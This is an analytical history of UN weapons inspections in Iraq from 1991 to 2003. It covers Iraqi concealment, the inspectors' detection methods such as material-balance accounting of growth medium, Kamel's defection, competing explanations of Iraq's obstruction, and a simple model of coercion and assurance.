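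Ekéus believed he had no other way to compel Iraq, according to *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities*, a declassified US Department of Defense note. He argued that the deal on sensitive sites secured a commitment to inspections everywhere and added to UNSCOM's rights. But according to the note, Iraq then used the rules to delay inspectors and limit what they could see.

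Watching a site's exits was a reasonable way to guard against trucks carrying material away, but it could not stop people inside from burning documents. In September 1997, inspectors waiting to enter a site that Iraq had declared sensitive filmed people moving files, burning documents and dumping ash into a river.

The agreement failed its first test within a month. On 16 and 18 July Iraq stopped a team on the road to a Special Republican Guard site, saying the route crossed "presidential areas". Ekéus's later account of the rules mentions presidential palaces, but the list of sensitive sites in the UN's 1996 report does not. Aziz blamed confusion and offered to attend a visit on 21 July. The Iraqis there acknowledged suspicious vehicle movements nearby, but said the vehicles had been carrying concrete pillars about the size and shape of Scud missiles.

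In August Aziz reaffirmed the promise of access and asked UNSCOM to pause its concealment inspections. Ekéus (1996) reports in *Letter dated 3 September 1996 from the Executive Chairman* that he refused the request.

### What made Iraq give way?

Duelfer thinks Iraq learned from weak responses that obstruction carried little penalty. The Council would not go to war over a missing key or a late form, so Iraq kept most of its obstruction too minor to punish. The Washington Institute similarly found that the Council met Iraq's challenges with "diminishing vigor". The 1996 disputes fit this reading well. Iraq was refusing more than before, and the Council answered with statements, a resolution and a diplomatic visit.

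The years in between fit less well with the idea that Iraq decided in August 1991 that defiance was safe. Its confrontations with inspectors should then have multiplied, but Tucker observed that they became relatively rare after the first years because Iraq wanted to improve its image and end the embargo. Its biggest concession was to accept permanent monitoring in November 1993, after two years of calling the plan unlawful. This followed months of talks and came ten months after the last air raids. Even Duelfer (2000), in *Interview with Charles Duelfer*, calls it "an enormous step forward".

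However, inspectors were also asking for less in that period. Duelfer recalls that UNSCOM spent nearly all of 1994 setting up the monitoring system and put aside its investigation of past weapons programmes. A government has less reason to obstruct inspectors fitting cameras in declared factories than inspectors trying to search its security services. The standoffs returned when UNSCOM resumed those searches, so the calm may have been due as much to what UNSCOM chose to inspect as to Iraq's attitude.

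People who credit sanctions and a united Council usually also credit force. In the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, Jessica Mathews gave three reasons for UNSCOM's early success. US troops were still in the region, which made the threat of force credible and immediate; the Council's five permanent members were united; and Saddam believed he could hide what he had. She thought this unity began to erode around 1995, when the United States became unclear about whether it wanted Iraq disarmed or Saddam gone.

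The embargo gave Iraq a reason to seek the inspectors' approval, but also something to bargain over. In autumn 1994 Iraq demanded an end to the embargo by 10 October and moved troops towards Kuwait. The United States sent forces, and Iraq pulled back. Duelfer thinks Iraq still counted the episode as progress, because it had caused debate in the Council and cost the Americans a lot of money.

The following May, Iraq offered to satisfy Ekéus about biological weapons if he reported favourably on chemical weapons and missiles. Ekéus knew that support in the Council was weakening, and his June report left out some of his own experts' doubts. In July, Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. After Hussein Kamel defected in August, Iraq had to withdraw that denial too. The prospect of selling oil had given Iraq a reason to seek a good report, but it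 tried to get one without telling the truth.

The air raids of January 1993 are also an imperfect test of whether bombing wins access. Iraq let UNSCOM's flights resume, but the attackers had other reasons to act, because Iraq had been crossing into the demilitarised zone on the Kuwaiti border and increasing its military activity in the no-fly zones. Allowing the flights was also a much smaller concession than opening a Special Republican Guard base would have been.

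The embargo and a united Security Council probably did more than bombs to secure monitoring and routine access. The evidence that force helped is stronger for the standoffs in the car park and at the Agriculture Ministry, where Iraq gave way after explicit threats. Neither kind of pressure reliably got inspectors into the security services' sites in 1996. A credible threat of attack might have, but Ekéus did not believe he could make one.

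## What did Iraq hide, and how did inspectors find it?

Access to a site helped only if the inspectors knew what to look for, and Iraq wrote its declarations to mislead them. It did not declare two-thirds of its working missile force, more than half of its chemical weapons or any of its biological weapons, according to the Iraq collection of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a US research centre. Iraq later said it had secretly destroyed these weapons in the summer of 1991.

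Inspectors had to work out what Iraq had made and then establish that it was gone. They did fairly well at the first task, although the biological weapons took them more than four years. They never established that everything was gone.

### Cover stories and emptied buildings

Iraqi officials claimed that Tarmiya, a large uranium enrichment plant, tested high-voltage transformers. Tucker describes how Iraqi engineers had disguised the plant before the war. It had no security fence and no visible power supply, so Western analysts who studied photographs of it thought it was unimportant. The electricity came through an underground cable from a substation several kilometres away, and the plant needed no fence because it stood inside a large military zone. Iraqi intelligence knew roughly what American satellites could see, because the United States had shared satellite pictures with Iraq during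 the Iran-Iraq war in the 1980s.

Iraq also destroyed evidence before inspectors arrived. At its nuclear research centre, it flattened the building where engineers had tested calutrons and covered the ground with earth. At other nuclear sites it poured concrete over telltale features and painted floors to defeat sampling. At Salman Pak, a laboratory near Baghdad that had worked on germ weapons, Iraqis demolished several buildings two weeks before the first biological inspection team arrived in August 1991. They crushed a steel chamber for testing airborne germs, dumped it several kilometres away, bulldozed the site and spread fresh soil over it. The inspectors found piles of ash and melted ring binders.

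Iraq then admitted that it had done military research on germs at Salman Pak, but said the work had never gone beyond the laboratory. It gave the team about 70 vials of bacteria, according to UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003). In May 1992 it described the whole programme as "defensive", according to the United Nations chronology.

The biggest omission was Al Hakam, a desert factory that Iraq built between March and December 1988 to make biological agents in bulk (UNMOVIC 2005). In April 1991 Saddam approved converting it to make animal feed and a bacterial pesticide (Smithson, *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*). UNSCOM inspected Al Hakam that year, noticed that its equipment could serve either purpose and found no conclusive proof of weapons work. Many inspectors thought nobody could have made germ weapons there, because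 the buildings had nothing to contain the germs and the staff would have been in great danger. But Iraq had accepted that danger, and it kept the factory running until 1995 and expanded it.

Rihab Taha, the microbiologist who ran the biological research, made her scientists sign a document in 1991 saying they would be executed if they revealed the weapons work. Iraqi agents also bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and planted spies on UNSCOM's Baghdad staff. After 1992, inspectors who raided suspected weapons stores repeatedly found nothing. This was partly because Iraqi intelligence learned of the targets in advance, as Tucker wrote in 1996, but also because most of the weapons were gone, as became clear later.

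### What each method could catch

From September 1991 the United States flew a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over Iraq on UNSCOM's behalf. UNSCOM chose what to photograph and kept the film. The photographs helped it find undeclared sites, plan inspections and check places it had already visited. Pictures from above worked best on large objects that Iraq had to move, like the calutrons on their trucks. But in July 1991 US satellites spotted what looked like undeclared Scud missiles at an army base, and inspectors who reached Iraq within 48 hours found decoys.

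Photographs were much worse at revealing germ weapons, because a factory that makes them can look like any other from the air. During the 1991 war the coalition bombed an infant formula plant that had no part in the programme, and its planners did not know what Al Hakam was. American analysts at first objected when inspectors contradicted them. Ekéus had both groups study the pictures together, and the analysts' interpretations improved.

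Analysts often needed a human source to make sense of an image. They had puzzled over pictures of huge saucer-shaped objects until a source helped inspectors identify them as calutrons.

Sampling could show what had once been at a site. In 1996 UNSCOM took samples from the place at Al Hakam where Iraq said it had dumped biological agents, and the laboratory found raised levels of anthrax spores. At a vaccine factory that had made botulinum toxin, samples and what staff remembered helped inspectors decide which equipment to destroy.

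Equipment could also cast doubt on a cover story. Iraq said Al Hakam's spray dryer was for making a crop pesticide, but it could produce particles so fine that they would hang in the air, where people could breathe them in, instead of settling on plants. This made inspectors suspicious but didn't prove anything.

Interviews were slow, and they frightened the Iraqis involved. Inspectors could usually speak to only a few senior staff at a plant, while government minders filmed the conversation. A former team leader wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the Iraqis' lives were at stake. Still, when interrogators kept asking about the same contradictions over several years, officials sometimes revealed something by accident.

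Inspectors could learn as much from what Iraqis left out as from what they said. Iraq declared that only ten scientists had worked on germ weapons. UNSCOM noticed that Iraq had named people at the top and technicians at the bottom but hardly anyone in between, and deduced that it was hiding the middle managers. More than 150 scientists and senior technicians turned out to have worked on the weapons.

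Documents were the most direct evidence, as the papers from the car park siege had shown, but inspectors had to reach them before the Iraqis burned them.

Inspectors also used cameras and tags to stop Iraq from restarting its programmes in factories it could lawfully keep. The monitoring system was fully working by late 1994. In *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq*, a 1997 interview in Arms Control Today, Ekéus describes about 150 cameras sending live pictures to Baghdad and some 20 specialists making surprise visits every day. Inspectors tagged equipment with both civilian and military uses and kept a database of it. From 1996, governments also had to report sales of such goods to Iraq.

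The biological part of this system ran from 1995 to 1998 and is the only case of international monitoring for germ weapons, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. One weakness, which the chemical part shared, was that a factory could make a banned substance for a few weeks and then go back to its normal product, so inspectors had to keep watching closely.

Even legitimate production could help a weapons programme. Between 1992 and 1996 Al Hakam made roughly 40 tons of pesticide a year. A camera there would have recorded only pesticide production, but Smithson thinks Taha's group learned from the work how to dry anthrax, which it had previously produced only as a liquid.

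### The missing 17 tons

UNSCOM's most successful method was material balance accounting. Inspectors calculate how much material is unaccounted for by taking everything a country made or imported and subtracting what it used, what it destroyed and what they can find.

The item that mattered most was growth medium, the nutrient mixture on which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections, and a weapons factory needs a great deal. In late 1994 UNSCOM discovered that a state import agency had bought large quantities on behalf of the health ministry, according to the Middle East Policy Council. Tucker gives these figures:

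| Growth medium | Tons |
|---|---|
| Imported in 1988 | nearly 39 |
| Accounted for by UNSCOM | 22 |
| Left unexplained | 17 |
| Used by all Iraqi hospitals in a year, 1987 to 1994 | under 0.2 |

At that rate, 17 tons would have lasted the hospitals more than 85 years. Even if the 22 tons included no hospital use, eight years of hospital use would explain at most 1.6 tons of the gap. The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* gives different figures, with 42 tons bought and 20 missing, but the conclusion is the same.

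Iraq replied that it had sent the missing medium to four regional clinics, all of which had burned down in riots after the war. But the medium had arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, and hospitals buy it in packets of a kilogram or less because it spoils quickly once opened. Most of it was also the wrong kind for diagnosing patients, though it suited growing anthrax.

The method worked because Iraq could burn its own records but not the invoices kept by suppliers in Europe. Most suppliers were reluctant to talk, so Ekéus promised not to name them publicly. Members of the US Congress objected, and he conceded that the policy did little to deter other companies from selling to Iraq.

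The balance could not show where the medium had gone, so UNSCOM had to combine it with what inspectors had seen on site. When UNSCOM reviewed all its evidence in autumn 1994, it grew more suspicious that Al Hakam was a weapons plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The findings helped persuade the Security Council to keep the embargo despite pressure from France and Russia, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted to making biological agents in bulk.

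### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan on 7 August 1995. Iraq was still denying that it had filled weapons with germ agents. UNSCOM had told the Security Council in a report of 20 June that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's missiles and chemical weapons, and that the remaining doubts did not suggest an effort to hide a banned programme, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*.

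| Subject | What UNSCOM had by July 1995 | What it learned after the defection |
|---|---|---|
| Making germ agents | The missing growth medium and Iraq's admission | Iraqi documents on research and production |
| Putting them into weapons | Suspicion, which Iraq denied | Filled missile warheads and aircraft bombs, and trials of other weapons |
| Sites | Al Hakam and Salman Pak | Other major facilities, including a vaccine factory |
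| Missiles and chemical weapons | A picture it believed was nearly complete | Records and banned parts that Iraq had withheld |

Much of the new information came from the Iraqi government rather than from Kamel. Shortly after he left, the government showed UNSCOM crates in a chicken house on a farm that supposedly belonged to him. The crates held some 40 tons of documents, computer disks, videotapes and banned components. Tucker thinks Iraq handed them over to make Kamel's information less valuable. Blaming Kamel, as a traitor, also suited everyone who had helped hide the material.

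Kamel knew how thoroughly Iraq had penetrated UNSCOM. According to a Der Spiegel report that Tucker quotes, when Kamel met Ekéus in Amman, he recognised the UN interpreter as one of his own spies and refused to speak in front of him. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 and was killed.

The defection was lucky, but it came after the accounting had broken Iraq's main denial. Tucker suggests that the accounting may even have contributed to the defection, because UNSCOM had caught senior officials lying, which caused tension inside the regime.

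### Weapons destroyed without witnesses

Iraq described what had happened to its biological weapons only after the defection. Just before the 1991 war, it had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin or aflatoxin, a poison from mould. Smithson recounts that Saddam ordered Kamel to get rid of them before the inspectors came. The order passed down to Taha, whose staff treated the agents with chemicals and blew up the weapons. Iraq said the destruction took place in July and August 1991.

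Resolution 687 required Iraq to destroy the weapons under supervision, but Iraq destroyed them alone to conceal that they had existed. It said it had no complete records of the work. Inspectors who later wanted to check Iraq's account had only wreckage and contaminated soil to examine.

Iraq dug up fragments of warheads and bombs, along with several intact bombs. These finds supported part of Iraq's account. UNMOVIC accepted that Iraq had destroyed some weapons and agents in the places it named, but nobody could establish how much.

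Suppose Iraq made 8,000 litres of anthrax and poured all of it into the ground. If it had instead made 20,000 litres, poured away 8,000 and hidden the rest, the soil would look the same. To tell the two cases apart, inspectors would need a reliable figure for production, and most of their information on production came from Iraq.

Iraq said it had made a total of 30,000 litres of concentrated agents. UNSCOM estimated that the true amounts of anthrax and botulinum toxin could be two to four times what Iraq claimed, according to a US intelligence estimate quoted in *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*. Iraq could therefore have hidden at least as much of these two agents as it admitted making. But such estimates show how much a country could have produced, which may be more than it did produce, because growth medium can spoil and batches can fail.

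UNSCOM also had trouble verifying what had happened to smaller items. Iraq said it had destroyed the moulds for its germ bombs, but UNSCOM could not find the remains. Iraq also said it had sterilised the bacteria it used to start each batch, which would leave nothing to find. False details made Iraq's account less credible. According to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program*, the evidence showed that Iraq had not destroyed its special warheads when or where it claimed, and that it had made at least 25 more than it admitted.

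Better access could not have solved this, because even if inspectors had opened every building in Iraq and found nothing, the missing litres would still have been unaccounted for. In February and March 2003, almost twelve years after the event, Iraq gave UNMOVIC the first results of a study that tried to work out the quantities from the remains.

### The hunt for the concealment mechanism

Iraq was unusually open in the autumn of 1995 but began obstructing inspectors again early in 1996, according to the Washington Institute. UNSCOM responded by looking for the people hiding the weapons as well as the weapons themselves. It called these people and their procedures the "concealment mechanism."

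Ekéus reasoned that hiding weapons is such sensitive work that a government gives it only to its most trusted units. Those units have to move things, and inspectors can learn to recognise patterns in their movements. An inspection could therefore be useful even if it found no weapons, provided UNSCOM could watch how Iraq reacted.

UNSCOM's investigation led to the Special Republican Guard, and so to the standoffs of 1996. Because the Guard also protected Saddam, the evidence became harder to interpret. A convoy leaving a Guard base as inspectors approached might be carrying missile parts or papers about the president's security. If a search found nothing, UNSCOM could conclude that the site was clean or that the Guard had emptied it in time, so failed searches did little to weaken the theory that the Guard was hiding banned weapons. Studying Saddam's bodyguards also looked very much like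 spying on him, which later became one of the main accusations against UNSCOM.

### The tally, and what the inspectors got wrong

UNSCOM's largest job was destroying the chemical weapons. By June 1994 about 100 experts from 23 countries had overseen the destruction of more than 480,000 litres of chemical agents and over 28,000 munitions, according to *Nearly half a million liters of chemical warfare agents destroyed*. In June 1996 UNSCOM had Al Hakam blown up, with all its buildings and more than 300 pieces of equipment.

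The table combines UNMOVIC's account, a tally by the Commonwealth Institute (a US think tank), and the views Ekéus and the Washington Institute gave in 1997.

| Programme | What inspectors destroyed or removed | What they still suspected in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | More than 38,500 filled and empty munitions, 760 tons of agents and 3,300 tons of ingredients | Some agents, including the nerve agent VX |
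| Biological | Al Hakam, equipment from other sites, and 28 tons of growth medium and chemicals | Stocks of high-quality agents |
| Missile | Most of the Soviet-made Scuds, and production plants | A working force with launchers and perhaps germ or chemical warheads |
| Nuclear | The last weapon-usable uranium, in reactor fuel sent to Russia, and 600 tons of special alloys | A possible attempt to buy enriched uranium abroad |

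When inspectors left in 1998, they called their work unfinished, though the IAEA had got much further than UNSCOM, as the Arms Control Association notes. After the 2003 invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group could check the suspicions by searching the country and questioning captured officials, with no Iraqi government to obstruct it. It found no remaining stocks of banned weapons, according to The Conversation, and no active biological weapons programme. Smithson credits the inspections and the destruction of Al Hakam with effectively ending that programme.

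Until 1995 the inspectors underestimated what Iraq had made, especially its germ weapons, and afterwards they overestimated what it still had. The second mistake is understandable, because Iraq had lied about nearly everything and its accounts did not add up. But while the unexplained gaps justified further questions, they were weak evidence that weapons still existed.

The Iraq Survey Group (2004) suspected that Baghdad meant to resume germ weapons work one day. Several people told it that the pesticide work at Al Hakam was a cover to preserve the plant's equipment and skills. Iraq had also learned to make its own growth medium in the 1990s to get around sanctions. The investigators found no direct evidence that Iraq had used this medium to grow anthrax, but if it had, there would have been no foreign supplier's invoice to reveal the work.

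## Why did Iraq obstruct inspectors after destroying most of its weapons?

Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991, and the CIA later concluded that Iraq's major efforts at concealment ended in 1995. Yet Iraq refused inspectors more stubbornly in 1996 than it had in the previous two years. Many outsiders took this to mean that it still had weapons, because they assumed a government with nothing to hide could end the embargo by letting inspectors in.

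Iraq's own records point to other reasons. Saddam recorded many of his meetings with advisers, and US-led forces captured the recordings in 2003. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) uses them to follow Iraqi thinking from year to year in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the Iraq chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, which sets out a general theory of why threats fail. The FBI also questioned Saddam in 2004, in 20 interviews and five conversations, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a US research group. The group also obtained the CIA's review of its own mistakes, *Misreading Intentions* (January 2006), which blames analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". The CIA took almost six years to release the review and, as Time noted, blacked out much of the explanation.

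All of this evidence has weaknesses. Prisoners want to look reasonable, the CIA was explaining its own failure, and Saddam's advisers had good reason not to contradict him. The recordings are probably the best evidence, since the speakers were not addressing foreigners.

### Keeping Iran guessing

One popular explanation is that Saddam wanted his enemies to think he still had the weapons. In remarks published by CBS News, a former CIA official said Saddam kept his disarmament secret from Iran but expected the CIA to discover it and the United States to then lift the sanctions. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* also reports that Saddam thought the CIA was much better at spying than it turned out to be. Some versions of the theory add Israel, or Iraqis who might rebel, to the people he wanted to scare.

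Saddam gave this view some support after his capture, when he told the FBI that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. But he could have feared exposing those weaknesses without bluffing about germ weapons, because an inspector's report on Iraqi bases would have helped Iran's military whether or not it believed Iraq had such weapons.

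Pauly found no new evidence for the bluff in the captured records. In the meetings he quotes, Saddam and his advisers talk about the Americans, the inspectors and the Security Council, and about what each already knows. At a meeting in 1998, shortly before the final break with UNSCOM, Saddam worried that his colleagues might suspect him of hiding weapons and told them, "We have nothing; not even one screw." That was an odd thing to tell senior officials if he wanted people at home to fear a secret arsenal.

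The lack of evidence does not rule out the theory that Saddam obstructed inspectors to keep Iran uncertain about his weapons, because the recordings are incomplete and he might not have shared such a plan. He may also have welcomed Iran's uncertainty without obstructing inspectors for that purpose. But Iraq kept telling the United Nations that the weapons were gone and spent years seeking a report that confirmed it, even though such a report would have ended the bluff.

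### The cheater's dilemma

Iraq's more immediate problem in 1991 was that it had already lied about its weapons programmes. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that from then until 2003 the leadership could not reveal more about its past programmes without making the Council less likely to lift sanctions, but that continuing to deny them would also keep the sanctions in place.

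Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's research on centrifuges for enriching uranium, recalled that Saddam ordered the work to resume straight after the war. Resolution 687 and the threat of renewed force changed his mind. He then took Hussein Kamel's advice to declare only what the UN and the IAEA already knew about. "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already," Kamel told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration. Tariq Aziz thought admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack.

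At Al-Atheer, where Iraq had worked on the design of a bomb, David Kay's inspectors gave Iraq a choice: it could explain the site's purpose better or have the site's eight buildings destroyed. According to Obeidi, Saddam let them destroy the buildings rather than admit that he had meant to make nuclear weapons. Iraq even hid papers that would have helped prove it had disarmed. Its records of using up and destroying its Scud missile fuel, for example, would also have shown that it had made one of the fuel's ingredients itself, which it had not admitted.

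In May 1995 Iraq's leaders discussed the dilemma openly. Aziz wanted to admit to a past biological weapons programme. He didn't expect this to satisfy the Americans, but he thought it would give France and Russia something to defend. Kamel agreed that some admissions were necessary but advised against revealing that Iraq had put germ agents into weapons. He suggested asking specialists how to close the question of the missing 17 tons. In July Iraq roughly followed this approach, admitting to the programme but denying that it had made weapons.

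A week after Kamel defected, Husam Amin, the head of Iraq's monitoring directorate, listed what Kamel knew and whether Iraq had declared it. Pauly says that Iraq disclosed everything on the list, and the CIA later accepted that Iraq had handed over the chicken farm documents in a genuine attempt to make a full disclosure while saving face. But the new information made matters worse, as Iraq had always feared a confession would. It shocked the UN and made it more suspicious, and Western analysts concluded that Iraq was good at hiding things and told the truth only when caught.

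The analysts' conclusion was reasonable, though, because Iraq had disclosed things mainly when it thought inspectors already knew them, and the inspectors could not tell a complete admission from another partial one.

Some of the obstruction may not have been Saddam's decision. Braut-Hegghammer stresses principal-agent problems, which arise when people who receive orders have their own interests and their boss cannot fully watch them. As Pauly summarises her argument, officials feared that a new disclosure would anger Saddam even if he had authorised it. An official who burned a file could therefore have been protecting himself. In a later talk on 2002 to 2003, Braut-Hegghammer argued that the regime found it much harder to make its subordinates cooperate than foreigners realised at the time. By then, any new admission of past deception would also have strengthened the case for war.

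Iraqi officials also could not disclose what they did not know. Iraq made more than 100,000 chemical munitions during its war with Iran, and *Some long-term effects of UNSCOM* (Duelfer, 2021) reports that the chaos of that war and the Gulf War left precise records of virtually nothing. Old shells kept turning up after 2003. Duelfer thinks UNSCOM was right to call Iraq's chemical declarations incomplete, but that the errors were too small to matter militarily.

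### Protecting the security services

From 1996 onwards, Iraq had Saddam's security to protect as well as old secrets, because UNSCOM was investigating the forces that guarded him. Inspectors had to learn where these forces were, how they communicated and how they moved when alarmed. Anyone planning a coup or an assassination would want the same information.

Saddam had grounds for this fear. In *Policy Speech on Iraq*, delivered at Georgetown University in March 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright noted with some satisfaction that there had been several coup attempts and that members of Saddam's own family had turned against him (Albright, 1997). She promised continued support for a united Iraqi opposition. An air force could also use a list of former weapons sites to choose targets. According to the CIA's review, Iraqi leaders took the investigation of concealment as proof that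 the weapons were a pretext for overthrowing them.

This explanation fits the sites that Iraq closed to inspectors in 1996, and it shows how Iraq could behave suspiciously with few or no weapons left. But it cannot explain Iraq's lies from 1991 to 1995, when most inspections were of laboratories, factories and ministries. The two explanations fit different years, and Iraq had little reason to tell inspectors which secret it was protecting.

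### The belief that sanctions would stay

Saddam doubted very early that cooperation would bring Iraq anything in return. In August 1991, four months after the ceasefire, he complained to advisers that he had given the Americans everything, including his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. "They didn't give you anything in exchange, not even a piece of bread," he said. The complaint was absurd in one respect, because the Americans could hardly reward Iraq for giving up these weapons when it had destroyed many of them in secret and was still denying that some had existed.

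Saddam still had some hope that sanctions would be lifted. The CIA's review found that when Iraq accepted permanent monitoring in November 1993, it expected them to end at once. In October 1994, after another disappointing UNSCOM report, Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait. In a recording, he calls the lifting of sanctions "our clear objective in this phase". France and Russia favoured easing the embargo in stages, and he hoped a crisis would widen their disagreement with the United States and Britain.

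Iraqi leaders grew more pessimistic about sanctions relief in 1995. When Aziz reported new questions about missiles, Saddam objected that if inspectors closed a file and then went looking for its key, they had never closed it. Aziz predicted that once the Americans ran out of technical and legal excuses, they would refuse relief for political reasons. Amir al-Sa'adi, a science adviser, compared the wait to the eight-year war with Iran, which the Iraqis had expected each year to end.

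Between November 1995 and January 1996, some of Saddam's advisers blamed the inspectors, claiming they wanted to keep their high UN salaries, while others blamed the coming US election. Saddam repeatedly said the choice was "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". By 1998 he was saying that Iraq had met 95% of the demands in three years and might spend another ten on the remaining 5% without result.

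People on the other side later conceded much of this. Ekéus said UNSCOM's biggest problem was "selling cooperation to the Iraqis", because its strategy depended on a credible promise to remove sanctions, and removing them was too politically risky for American leaders. Lee Feinstein, a former State Department official, recalled "a hostile Congress that would have leapt down our throats" if the administration had greatly loosened the sanctions.

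Albright's speech made the American position public. She rejected other governments' view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on banned weapons. She said Iraq had to prove its peaceful intentions by complying with all relevant Council resolutions, including those on missing Kuwaitis, stolen property, terrorism and the treatment of Iraq's own people. Albright then said the evidence was overwhelming that "Saddam Hussein's intentions will never be peaceful", but she also said that "a change in Iraq's government could lead to a change in U.S. policy".

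Iraq's UN ambassador, Nizar Hamdoon, replied the next day. His *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997) quotes paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, which set the terms for ending the oil embargo. Those terms did not require Iraq to have peaceful intentions, so he had a good case about the embargo. His case about sales to Iraq was weaker, because the resolution was vaguer on them. Even his good case was of little practical use, because the United States could veto an end to the oil embargo.

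In a less discouraging statement, collected by the Washington Institute, Albright said that US policy would not change unless Iraq did everything the Council required, which at least implies that full compliance could change it. She also told her Georgetown audience that if Iraq had complied early on, the oil trade would have resumed and its economy would have recovered. Nobody can test that claim, because Iraq did not comply then. Before August 1995 it had not met the conditions for relief, so the continuing embargo did not prove American bad faith. But after March 1997, Iraq could conclude from public statements that disarmament alone would not satisfy Washington.

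### Which explanation fits which years

The table below gives Pauly's ratings of how much Iraqi leaders believed the threats against them in each period, and how much they believed that giving in would spare them. The last column compares his evidence with the other explanations.

| Period | Did Iraq give way? | Belief in the threat | Belief in the assurance | What best explains Iraq's behaviour |
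|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Yes | High | High | Hope for a short inspection and an end to sanctions |
| 1991–93 | Yes | High | Medium | Fear of confessing, and at first a wish to keep its options open |
| 1994 | No | High | Low | Frustration that concessions had brought no relief |
| 1995 | Yes | High | Medium | Kamel's defection, which made old secrets useless |
| 1996–98 | No | High | Low | Belief that sanctions would stay, and protection of the security services |
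| 2002 | Yes | Higher | Low | Fear of invasion, with no programme left to give up |
| 2003 | No | Higher | Lower | Expectation of war whatever Iraq did |

Iraqi leaders took the threats seriously throughout, so doubt about them cannot explain why Iraq gave in during some years and not others. The rating for 1995 is the least convincing. Saddam's advisers had been pessimistic about sanctions all year, and Iraq had no new promise of sanctions relief when it confessed. It confessed because Kamel was talking to its enemies.

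The table has no entry for 1999 to late 2002, when no inspectors were in Iraq. Saddam mentioned Iran to the FBI when discussing his refusal to let them back, so concern about Iran may have mattered most in those years.

Another motive, according to the Iraq Survey Group, was Saddam's intention to rebuild at least some of his weapons if sanctions eased (summarised in Los Angeles Times, 2005). That may explain why Iraq valued its scientists and equipment. It doesn't explain the obstruction well, because the plan depended on ending the sanctions and the obstruction helped prolong them.

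### How a stronger threat can weaken an assurance

Pauly argues more broadly that governments and scholars pay too much attention to making threats believable. By various counts, US threats have succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time. A threat also needs an assurance that it won't be carried out if the target complies, and he argues that strengthening the threat can undermine the assurance. He calls this the assurance dilemma. For example, massing an army on the border makes an attack more believable, but also makes it harder to believe that the army will go home.

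A government that promises to lift a punishment in return for compliance may mean it and still fail to do so. It may have several demands but only one punishment, which stays in place when the target meets just one of them. Allies or a legislature may keep the punishment going. Or a concession may reveal something that makes the government angrier. Iraq faced all three problems. The United States tied sanctions to Iraq's treatment of Kuwait and its human rights record as well as its weapons, Congress opposed relief, and Iraq's confessions in 1995 increased suspicion.

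Pauly recommends attaching a separate punishment to each demand, controlling anyone who could spoil the deal, and telling the threatened state what you already know, so that it has less to fear from admitting it. The last idea poses a problem for inspectors, because Iraq, if shown more evidence, might have admitted only what that evidence revealed.

Some critics of US policy draw the opposite lesson, that Iraq held out because the sanctions were too easy to evade or because Saddam doubted that Americans would accept casualties. The recordings give them some support. In 1998 one of his vice presidents argued that the United States would not invade, and Saddam agreed that a full-scale war was unlikely. But he expected bombing and still chose it over further compliance. A believable threat of invasion might have changed his mind in 1998, since such a threat helped get inspectors back in 2002.

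### A simple model of compliance

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why assurance matters so much. Suppose a state must give up something it values at V or face a punishment that would do it harm equal to P. If it defies the demand, the punishment comes with probability p. If it complies, there is a probability a that the punishment ends or never comes.

Defiance costs p × P on average. Compliance costs V, plus a remaining risk of punishment worth (1 − a) × P. The state therefore complies only if

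V < (p + a − 1) × P

The part in brackets is the chance of punishment after defiance minus the chance of punishment after compliance. Take a very believable threat, with p = 0.9:

| Chance that compliance ends the punishment (a) | p + a − 1 | Compliance requires V below, if P = 100 | Compliance requires V below, if P = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 70 | 140 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | −5 | −10 |

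When the assurance is good, the state will give up something worth almost 70 to avoid a punishment of 100. When a falls to 0.2, it will give up only minor things. At 0.05 it refuses even if it would have to give up nothing, because compliance is slightly more dangerous than defiance. Doubling the punishment then makes matters worse. Whenever p + a is below 1, a larger threat can't help, and the threatening side has to make either the punishment for defiance more certain (raise p) or the assurance more believable (raise a).

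The assurance dilemma makes the first of these less useful than it looks. Suppose a military build-up raises p from 0.8 to 0.95 but frightens the state so much that a drops from 0.5 to 0.3. If P is 100, the most the state will give up falls from 30 to 25, even though the threat is more believable.

The rival explanations of Iraq's behaviour affect different terms in the formula. Saddam's safety, and any value he saw in keeping Iran uncertain about his weapons, are part of *V*. The cheater's dilemma lowers *a* because each confession makes relief less likely, and the American statements of 1997 lowered it too. If *a* was low enough, Iraq could rationally turn inspectors away even with no weapons to protect.

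The formula can also partly explain why Iraq let inspectors back in in November 2002 despite poor assurance, a case where Pauly admits that his theory fails. If p rises to 1, the limit is still 5 even when a is only 0.05. Iraq had no weapons programme left to surrender, so even a small chance of avoiding an invasion could be worth taking.

The model has only one punishment, while Iraq faced sanctions if it complied and sanctions plus bombing if it did not. It represents the state as one person, but Saddam decided how to respond to an embargo that hurt ordinary Iraqis most, and his officials did not always carry out his orders. It also leaves out partial concessions and changes over time. Its probabilities are beliefs, which may be wrong, and France and Russia might have given Iraq a different value of *a* than Washington did.

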